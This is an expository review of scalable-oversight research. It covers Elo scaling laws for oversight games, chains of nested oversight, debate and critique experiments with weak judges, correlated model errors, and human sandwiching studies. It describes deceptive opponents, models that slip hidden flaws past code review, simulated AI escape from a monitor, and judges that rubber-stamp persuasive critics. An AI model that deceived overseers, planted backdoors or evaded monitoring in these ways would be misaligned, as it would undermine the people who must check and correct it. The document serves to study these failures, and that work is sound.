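To compare the players, Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. A rating sums up a player's results in one number, and the difference between two ratings gives the odds of a win. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points raises the chance of winning to 64%, a lead of 200 points to 76%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%, or odds of ten to one. These chances depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding the same number of points to everyone's rating doesn't change them.

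A model may be better at catching deception than at practising it, so each model has two ratings in each game, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. Engels and colleagues played every overseer against every opponent, then chose the ratings that best predicted the win rates. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer from two anonymous models. The scaling law predicts a model's game ratings from this general rating.

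### From general ability to skill at a game

Engels and colleagues proposed a curve with three phases:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Here g is a model's general rating and E(g) is its rating at the game. Below g₁, the model is too weak to play properly, like a toddler who cannot make legal chess moves, and small gains in general ability make no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general rating adds m points to the game rating. If m is 0.5, a model that gains 100 general points gains 50 game points. Above g₂, the model plays as well as the game allows, as most adults do at tic-tac-toe, so further general ability doesn't help. The rise between g₁ and g₂ may not really be straight, but Engels and colleagues treated it as a line for simplicity.

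A set of players may cover only part of the curve. For example, chess results for the students of one university would probably show neither plateau. Engels and colleagues therefore compared four shapes for each game: a straight line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau, and the full curve. They chose among these shapes using the Akaike information criterion, a score that favours a close fit but penalises each extra parameter.

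They first tried the idea on a counting game that has little to do with oversight. Two players count upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. This works because the first player can always say enough numbers to make five numbers across the second player's turn and their own. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs then played each other.

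All three phases appeared. Weak models often wrote programs that broke the rules, and their ratings were flat. The ratings of mid-range models rose roughly linearly with general ability. The strongest models found the winning strategy, and their ratings levelled off, higher for the first player than for the second, as expected in a game the first player can always win. A few models did not fit the curve when they played first, which Engels and colleagues attribute to flaws in the Chatbot Arena ratings.

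The counting game is an easy test, because it has a perfect strategy that a short program can carry out. Nobody knows where the upper plateau lies for judging arguments or reviewing code. On the fitted curve, an overseer never gets worse as it becomes more capable. Oversight can still get worse, because opponents also improve with capability, along a separate curve.

### Four oversight games

The overseer has a different task in each of the four main games. In Mafia, a party game, the overseer model plays all five villagers, who try to work out which of the six players is secretly against them and vote players out after each discussion. In Debate, the overseer picks a side after three rounds of argument. In Backdoor Code, the opponent tries to add a hidden flaw to a program and the overseer tries to notice it. In Wargames, a simulation, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape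 and a monitor tries to contain it.

| Game | How overseers' ratings change with general ability | How opponents' ratings change with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rise steeply | Rise, but less steeply |
| Debate | Rise | Stay about flat |
| Backdoor Code | Stay nearly flat | Rise steeply |
| Wargames | Rise | Rise slowly, with more scatter |

Debate looks the most promising of the four games. The same model argues both sides in each match, so one copy defends the truth and the other attacks it. The flat line means that judges made about as many mistakes with strong debaters as with weak ones. Engels and colleagues drew 20 questions from each of four collections, and the pattern was similar in all of them. This is good news about deception, but the theory of debate predicts that stronger debaters will make the judge more accurate, which would appear as a downward slope for the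 debaters. In an early version of their calculations, Engels and colleagues treated any slightly negative slope as zero, so those estimates could not have included a small benefit of this kind.

In Backdoor Code the overseers had higher ratings than the opponents, but the opponents gained more from extra ability. Engels and colleagues traced this to programming skill. More capable models more often managed to add a working flaw, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice. The opponents' steep slope may therefore flatten once models can nearly always produce a working flaw, unless they also start getting better at hiding it.

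The Wargames results depend heavily on a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrates the story and decides who wins. Engels and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the game to make escape harder, for example by telling the narrator to be strict, but this made little difference. They acknowledged that writing plans for an imaginary escape is very different from carrying out a real one. They also warned that adding a second hidden player to Mafia, or giving some villagers special roles, could change both slopes.

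### Why the slopes matter

Suppose both sides are on the rising part of their curves, where overseers have slope m_G and opponents have slope m_H. If both gain x points of general ability, the opponent's lead at the game changes by

$$(m_H - m_G) \times x$$

For example, take an overseer that wins half its games against a somewhat more capable opponent. Both then gain 200 general points, so the general gap between them stays the same. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the opponent's is 0.5, the overseer gains 200 game points, the opponent gains 100, and the overseer wins 64% of the time. If the slopes are swapped, the overseer wins only 36% of the time.

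The slopes therefore determine whether the limit on oversight depends only on the capability gap or also on absolute capability. If the slopes are equal, an overseer 100 points behind does as well against strong models as against weak ones. In Backdoor Code, the overseers start ahead but the opponents gain faster, so the two lines would cross if neither levels off first. Beyond the crossing, a model would be better at getting a flaw past review than an equally capable model would be at finding it. Engels and colleagues drew this conclusion, with the same condition, in a summary of their paper.

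The outlook is worse with human overseers. A person's general rating stays roughly constant, so the overseers' slope no longer helps, and the person loses m_H points relative to the opponent at the game for every general point the opponent gains. Oversight then deteriorates whenever the opponents' slope is above zero, until the opponents reach their upper plateau. Mafia and Wargames favour oversight only if the overseers improve as well. Of the four games, only Debate had an opponents' slope low enough for a fixed overseer to cope with.

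### The arithmetic of nested oversight

To model nested oversight, Engels and colleagues divided the gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final model into n equal steps, with one check at each step. The chain succeeds only if every check succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose both slopes are 1, and the final model is 500 general points above the first overseer but only 300 points above it at the game. An opponent with the same general ability as the first overseer would then be 200 points behind at the game, so the rules favour overseers. With n steps, each opponent leads its overseer by 500/n − 200 game points, and the chain's chance of success is

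$$p(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(500/n - 200)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

| Steps | General gap at each step | Opponent's lead at the game | Chance that one check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | −75 | 61% | 14% |
| 5 | 100 | −100 | 64% | 11% |

Going from one step to two almost triples the chance that each check succeeds, to 43%, but both checks have to succeed, which happens only 18% of the time (43% of 43%). With a third step, the better odds at each check no longer make up for the extra check. Even smaller steps don't help, because the overseer wins only 76% of the time even against an opponent of equal general ability. With ten steps, all the checks would succeed about 3% of the time.

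Nested oversight does far better when the game strongly favours overseers. If the general gap is 1,500 points but the gap at the game is only 500, a single check succeeds about 5% of the time, while a chain of nine checks succeeds about 93% of the time. Engels and colleagues proved that in very one-sided games like this, the best number of steps approaches the general gap times ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points. If opponents have the advantage at equal ability, they calculated that a single step works best, because each extra step would be another game that the overseer would probably lose.

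Even a good chain gets less reliable as it gets longer, because small errors accumulate, as they do in amplification. If the rules and the size of each step stay the same, doubling the gap squares the chance of success, so the 93% chain falls to about 86% and the 18% chain to about 3%. Under these assumptions, nested oversight doesn't stop working at a definite point, but how far it can usefully reach depends on how strongly the game favours the overseer.

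These figures are for equal steps only. Engels and colleagues noted that a different arrangement might do better, so within their model nested oversight could do at least as well as the best equal-step result.

### Estimates for a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues then applied the same arithmetic to the lines they had fitted to the four games. They presented these estimates at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. For a final model 400 general points above the first overseer, with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were:

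| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. The low figure for Debate may also have little to do with the 400-point gap. If the debaters' line is flat, a judge does about as well against a much stronger debater as against one at its own level. A result near 50% would then mean that the first judge in the chain was too weak to follow any debate, and starting with a better judge would help more than narrowing the gap.

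Success rates fall further as the gap widens. Engels and colleagues wrote in their summary that success rates drop to nearly zero beyond a gap of roughly 1,000 points, but in the paper the curve for Debate levels off at about 50%. Backdoor Code also has a middle range of gaps where two steps work better than one. For larger gaps a single step is best again, apparently because the stronger opponents outperform equally capable overseers.

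For comparison, Engels and colleagues cited US safety standards of less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for civil aircraft and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. They also pointed out that developers might have to run such a chain many times. If each run fails with probability p and a single failure means losing control for good, the number of runs after which control has only an even chance of surviving is

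$$\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

At a failure rate of 7%, as in the favourable nine-step chain, that is between nine and ten runs. By this standard, all the estimates for the four games are extremely poor.

### How far to trust the numbers

The estimates extend well beyond the data. The general ratings of the 14 models spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so at least one end of every 400-point chain is a hypothetical model on an extension of a fitted line. Engels and colleagues also assumed that neither line would level off. The estimates are too high if overseers plateau first and too low if opponents do. The direction of the slopes is more reliable than the percentages because it does not depend on extending the lines, but it too comes from models that newer ones have long surpassed.

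Studies of board games give some independent reason to expect straight lines. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites work on Hex, Pentago and Connect Four in which multiplying the computing power used in training by a fixed factor added a roughly constant number of Elo points. If general ratings grow in the same way, game ratings will rise in a straight line with them. But those programs trained on the game they played. A language model picks up most of its skill at Mafia or code review while learning other things, and that skill may grow less steadily.

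The scaling law also uses Chatbot Arena ratings to represent general ability, which is a problem because the ratings measure which answers people prefer. Engels and colleagues noted that a model can gain votes by suiting people's tastes without being more intelligent. If newer models were both more intelligent and better at pleasing voters, the ratings would overstate their gains in ability and the fitted slopes would be too shallow.

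General ability may not be the main thing that makes a good overseer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) compared nine language models acting as safety monitors with the best possible performance on their task. The models fell short by 30 to 49 percentage points, and the gap was not clearly smaller for more capable models. A study of nine models, though, could have detected only a large effect. When the researchers' instructions included a procedure for making the right comparison, average accuracy among seven models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. A flat slope for overseers, like the one in Backdoor Code, might therefore reflect poor instructions as well as a real limit on what more capable overseers can do.

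Elo ratings also leave out how well a player does against particular opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a set of chess matches in which one program had a rating of 1890, based on games against the chess engine Stockfish, while two rivals had ratings of 2001 and 2021. The Elo formula gives the weaker program expected scores of about 35% and 32% against them, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1% and won both matches. Engels and colleagues fitted their ratings to all the pairings at once to avoid relying on a single opponent, but one number per role still can't represent an overseer that does well against most opponents and very badly against one. That omission could be serious for oversight, since an opponent needs only one weakness to exploit.

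Engels and colleagues also told the opponents in the four games to deceive, rather than training them to, because many of the models were proprietary and outsiders could not retrain them. They thought this might understate what a truly adversarial model could do. This concern applies most to the flat line in Debate, because debaters who hadn't been trained to win may have had no chance to learn what persuades a particular judge. The overseers had no special training either, so it is hard to know how training both sides would change the balance.

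The estimates for nested oversight depend on another untested assumption, that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. Engels and colleagues ran only single checks and multiplied the results. In the two-step example, independent checks with a 43% chance each give 18% overall. The real figure could be anywhere from 0%, if the second check always failed after the first succeeded, to 43%, if the two always succeeded or failed together.

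In a nested chain, each model that passes its check must then reliably oversee the next. Winning a game, by catching a model in a lie in Mafia or finding the flaw it added to a program, does not make that model reliable. Getting a reliable overseer would take a further step, such as retraining the model or discarding it and trying another, and the games do not measure how well such a step would work.

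Three of the four games give the overseer no assistant, so they show how a weaker model fares against a stronger one but not how much help from AI would add. Even in Debate, the ratings alone do not show how much the debate helped the judge. In this framework, the judge's own resistance to deception limits Debate, because once the judge's rating stops rising, only a change in the debaters can improve the result. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir et al., 2025) proposes a more direct measure of an oversight method, the agent score difference, which is how much better an AI system scores under that method when it tells the truth than when it deceives. A method could do well on this measure even with a weak judge, as long as honesty still scored higher than deception.

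## Experiments in which a weaker model judges a stronger one

Several research groups have directly measured how much debate helps a judge. They have stronger models debate, make a weaker model the judge, and compare its verdicts with those it reaches alone or after hearing only one side. They use the models as they are, without training the debaters to win, which makes it easy to try different combinations of judge and debater.

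### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judge could not read. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes the usual set-up. The stories are 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and the debaters can show the judge quotations that the system has verified. They defend two rival answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

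Khan and colleagues made debaters stronger by having each one write several arguments and keeping the one that did best with the judge. They counted a debater as more persuasive if it won more of its debates. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which is the result supporters of debate hope for. The design suits the question because the judge stayed the same while the debaters improved.

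In consultancy, where one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, the trend was the opposite, and stronger consultants made the judge less accurate. Michael warned against reading too much into that contrast, because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that always believed the consultant would be right exactly half the time, no matter how capable the consultant was.

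### Missing facts and missing ability

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks than in the hidden-text experiments. According to Carro and colleagues, debate also did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly.

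Hiding a text from the judge creates a gap in information, which is different from a gap in ability. Suppose the question is why a character left home. A judge who has not read the story cannot know, but one certified quotation may settle it, and understanding the quotation takes no special skill. Now suppose the judge has to decide whether a program works for every possible input. It can see the whole program but lacks the skill to work out what the program does. A debater can offer an argument about what it does, but no system certifies that the argument is sound.

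As models improve, the gap in ability between debater and judge can keep growing, but the advantage a debater gets from hidden text levels off. Once a debater can read an 8,000-word story carefully, a stronger one has little more to find in it. The result from Khan and colleagues is therefore good evidence that debate brings out facts the judge lacks, which will matter when an AI agent has read thousands of files that its overseer has not. It is weaker evidence about debates in which the judge has trouble following the arguments.

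The choice of comparison also affects how good debate looks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the early experiments found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In ordinary use, an assistant would defend its own answer. If it were right 80% of the time, a judge who always agreed with it would be too. In the experiments, the same judge would be right only 50% of the time, which makes almost any alternative to consultancy look better.

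### What makes a critic useful

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment that avoids both problems. The judge saw the whole task, and no model had to defend an answer it thought wrong. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, chose whether to agree and gave its reasons. The judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. For comparison, the judge also labelled solutions with only the proposer's argument and with no arguments.

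The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into another. The same researchers added competition mathematics in a June 2026 follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

They scored judges by macro-F1, because a judge can get a decent accuracy by approving everything. F1 for one label is

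$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the label "correct", precision is the share of approved solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, because it identifies none of the incorrect solutions.

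| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +0.187 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +0.152 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +0.172 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +0.002 |
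| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.010 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +0.049 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | −0.004 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | −0.050 |

The last column shows the gain from assistance, in macro-F1 rather than accuracy. It is large for three pairings, small for one, and close to zero or negative for the other four. Elasky and colleagues mainly compared debate with consultancy, which makes debate look more effective, especially in mathematics. There, every judge did worse after hearing only the proposer than after seeing the solution alone. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from reversing that loss.

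When debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions. In the three pairings with large gains, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. For training, approving fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for faulty work.

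Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference for these pairings. On the programming problems, adding more argument from the proposer's side through a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate. The benefit in the work by Saunders and colleagues also came from a single critique.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate worked in the original study only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge could already classify solutions about as well as the critic. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough. The stronger models solved 60–74% of problems but classified 76–91% of solutions correctly.

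This condition is a capability gap in checking, and a gap in solving does not predict it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, against 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet it gained more from debate than any other judge. The smaller gpt-oss model solved 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Because there were so few pairings, and the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues treated the condition as a well-supported hypothesis, not a law.

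### Checking the critic or copying it

A more knowledgeable critic does not help a judge that ignores its evidence. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of the judges' written reasoning to see whether they had worked through the solution themselves. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges had done so in at least 91% of correct verdicts after hearing a critic. In the two where debate failed, judges worked through the solution less often with a critic than without one. The smaller gpt-oss model did so 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one. When it didn't work through the solution, it mostly summarised what each side had said.

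The follow-up study describes this as a capability threshold for the judge, which varies with the kind of task. Judges below it summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check. Carro and colleagues found a more severe failure in their own experiment, where debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the accuracy of a small judge, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. The judge, like the critic, therefore needs a minimum level of capability, and debate can make a judge below that level less accurate.

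Even judges above the floor may rely on the critic more than their written reasoning suggests. In the original study, judges that benefited scored within about 3 percentage points of the critic. In the follow-up study's larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, which both the critic and the judge are more likely to get wrong. But Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to check for themselves.

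If so, copying is useful when the critic is honest, and a weak judge's verdicts should improve as its critics do, even if the judge never gets better. But the judge would offer little resistance to a dishonest critic that supported a false answer. These experiments tested only honest critics. One commenter on the follow-up objected that a critic free to agree with the proposer was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to a debater. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol was not adversarial and said they planned to test both adversarial and non-adversarial versions under training.

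The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, since it penalises judges who mostly give one verdict, even if their verdicts are no less informative. In reply, Elasky and colleagues reported ordinary accuracy. By that measure, debate beat consultancy by about 11 points in both puzzle pairings, by 7.6 points in the larger Qwen pairing on code, and by 2.5 and 5.0 points in two mathematics pairings. The other three differences could have been due to chance. The main pattern therefore holds, but its size depends on details such as the judge's instructions. A simpler set cut the macro-F1 advantage on code in the larger Qwen pairing from 14 points to about 7.

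### Selecting the most convincing arguments

Researchers can make debaters more persuasive without training them by generating many arguments and selecting the ones the judge likes best. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues, applied this to both sides. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge estimated how likely each solution was to be correct after reading each critique. In the ideal version of this game, the proposer picks the solution that does best against its most damaging critique:

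$$\max_{a}\ \min_{c}\ J(a, c)$$

Here a is a solution, c is a critique of it, and J is the judge's score. To apply less than maximum pressure, Gould and colleagues calculated what would happen if each side drew only n options at random, with repeats allowed, and kept its best. If a solution has rank r among N, with N the highest, the chance of selecting it is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

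With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and about an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n for one side makes that side more persuasive without changing the underlying model. Gould and colleagues measured how often the selected solution was correct, because that is what training with debate is supposed to improve. Most other studies report the judge's accuracy, which can differ from this rate.

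One test used ten programming problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. When solutions were selected by the judge's approval alone, increasing the selection pressure led the judge to approve more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Critics of AI-assisted oversight expect this pattern, in which better persuasion produces worse results. Showing the judge a critique of each solution removed the effect, and adding the proposer's rebuttal raised accuracy further. On a set of visual puzzles, however, selecting by approval alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, so relying on an unaided judge does not always reduce accuracy.

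Selecting the most effective of ten critiques made almost no difference compared with using an ordinary one. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that one independent critique gives most of the benefit. But the test was weak, because the main comparison used 28 questions and selecting from a limited pool made the estimates noisier where strong critiques should have mattered most. Some accuracy curves had also begun to bend downwards at the highest pressure, which Arcadia Alignment took as a possible early sign of the proposer exploiting the judge despite the critic.

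Rebuttals did not always help either, and on problems that called for formal proofs they lowered accuracy. To save money, the researchers had switched off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics had to look for flaws while they wrote. A critic would often announce several flaws, correct itself, and only then find a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust the critic. Critics that could reason before writing might do better.

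### When the assistants reach agreement before the judge decides

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspected that weak judges do badly with debate because they have to choose between two arguments they cannot follow. In their alternative, the two stronger models look for the crux, the point their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either model may switch to the other's answer. The discussion ends when the models agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives the final answer.

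They tested it on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. There were two pairs of stronger models and two main judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, model pair and question set. Average accuracy was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
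| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The rise from 19.6% to 49.2% overstates how much debate helped. Alone, the judge had to choose from all the options, while in a debate it chose between two answers, one of which was right, so guessing would have given 50%. On average, then, the debates did not help these judges pick the right side. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, accuracy was only 33–44% with debate, compared with 51–58% when the judge read the two models' arguments separately. The exchange itself therefore seems to have misled the judge on these questions.

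Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strength, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the stronger models. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 percentage points more accurate than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate for the two stronger judges. Their explanation is that a more capable judge can learn from opposing arguments, while a weaker one does better if it only has to confirm an agreement. The reversal rests on three judges and one pair of models, but it fits Irving and Askell's earlier proposal, based on intuition, that debate requires a minimum level of judge ability.

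Disagreement resolution mostly replaces a weak judge's decision with the answer the stronger models agree on. When those models agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the method's accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the agreed answers are correct. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have given about 65% accuracy, slightly more than the 62.1% that the discussions achieved. The GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 pair scored about 3 points above its better member, but the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 pair scored about 8 points below Claude alone.

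The method also depends on the stronger models being honest. Jiang and colleagues assumed that these models would follow their instructions and reason reliably, and warned of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on a wrong answer. A judge that accepts almost every agreement cannot catch these. Disagreement resolution may be a good way to get answers from trustworthy models far more capable than the judge, but it gives little protection against untrustworthy ones.

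### Mistakes that strong models share

All of these methods need at least one stronger model to detect the error. A critic that makes the same mistake as the proposer will approve the faulty solution, and two models with the same false belief will never disagree about it. Elasky and colleagues saw signs of this in their critics, which erred mostly by endorsing bad solutions and only rarely by inventing flaws in good ones.

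Goel and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Simply counting how often two models agree is not enough, because two accurate models will usually agree by both being right. Goel and colleagues therefore compared the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two models that are equally accurate but make their mistakes independently:

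$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

For example, if two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every possible answer, so it can detect similarities that don't appear in their final answers. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

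Oversight could get worse as models improve if their mistakes also become more alike. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of questions, and its critic shares 30% of those mistakes and catches the rest. Then 6% of all answers are wrong and go unnoticed. Suppose a later model is wrong on only 8% of questions, but its critic shares 90% of those mistakes. Then 7.2% of all answers are wrong and go unnoticed, although the model makes fewer than half as many mistakes. Whether this happens depends on how quickly mistakes become alike compared with how quickly they become rarer. Such a limit on oversight would come from the models' absolute capability, and a better judge would help only if it made different mistakes.

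Kim and colleagues (2025), cited in Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), studied more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model built to choose between fixed answers without writing an explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Using each company's more expensive model did not fix this.

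They also tried sending the uncertain verdicts to a second judge. Even when they chose the cut-off with hindsight, this gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. They counted a verdict as wrong when it differed from human ratings, which may explain part of the apparent similarity between the judges' errors. On most of the sets with graded scales, the models gave lower scores than the human raters, which may reflect a different understanding of the scale rather than a shared blind spot.

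Juries of models have brought similarly small gains. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) formed juries of three from their five best small judges, which raised accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. Having judges discuss their verdicts lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried. But the judges were given the reference answer, so they were mostly comparing answers rather than overseeing a stronger model. Accuracy was also already close to 90%, which left less room for improvement.

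In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave judges the harder task of detecting solutions that reached the right answer by an illegitimate shortcut, such as guessing the answer and checking that it fits. The judges did not see the reference answer. A single model agreed with human experts 71.6% of the time. A panel of models agreed with them 75.4% of the time when it excluded the model that wrote the solution, and 77.7% when it included that model. A majority vote of three judges, each as accurate as the single model and with independent errors, would agree with the experts about 80% of the time. The panel that excluded the model that wrote the solution found only 61% of the shortcuts the experts confirmed.

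### Why no one has yet located a limit

None of the 2026 experiments showed a judge benefiting from a critic and then losing that benefit as the debaters became stronger, but most of them could not have detected such a loss. Elasky and colleagues paired each judge with only one stronger model. The judge, the critic and the gap between them therefore all change from one pairing to the next, and nobody can tell which of them explains a difference in the gain. To separate a limit on the gap from a limit on absolute capability, every judge would have to judge debaters of several strengths on the same questions. Engels and colleagues' Debate game came closest to that design, and it showed no decline as the debaters got stronger.

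The critic and judge also usually came from the same model family, such as two sizes of Qwen. A commenter on the follow-up study pointed out that this could bias the results in either direction, because a judge may find a related model's arguments easier to understand but may also share that model's blind spots.

The lack of training also creates uncertainty in both directions. Developers train models to be truthful, and Jiang and colleagues note that such models often refuse to argue for answers they believe are wrong. A debater that argues weakly for a wrong answer is easy to beat, so experiments with assigned sides may make debate look safer than it is. But honest debaters have not learned how to persuade a particular judge either. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the main benefit of debate appears only over the course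 of training.

Selecting the best of many arguments is only a partial substitute for training. It can find the most persuasive argument among those a model already produces, but the search starts over with each question. With training, a debater could discover a trick that fools its judge on one question and then use it on all the others.

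## Experiments with people who are helped by AI

Model judges are cheap to run and can read thousands of debates, but in most proposals the final overseer is a person. People already have beliefs when they start reading an argument, and they can trust a machine too much or too little. Experiments with human overseers are slower and smaller than those with model judges, and many used assistants much weaker than today's.

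### Scoring non-experts against experts

To measure how well people oversee a model, researchers need tasks that the overseers cannot do alone but whose answers somebody knows. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts then score the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and a lot of nonsense. They cannot consult doctors or the medical literature, but doctors check the advice at the end. The non-experts are in the same position as anyone overseeing a model that outperforms all experts, except that experts can check their work.

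Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted freely with a language model while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which range from school to professional level. The other group answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words and had only five minutes for each question.

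| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people with the model beat the model's best score by about 10 points. But these results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues had left out one participant from each group who did better alone than the model did. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, feedback that real overseers would not get, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

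*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the data and suggests another, less flattering explanation for the result, which is that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This fits the explanation but proves little by itself, because people may talk longer about harder questions.

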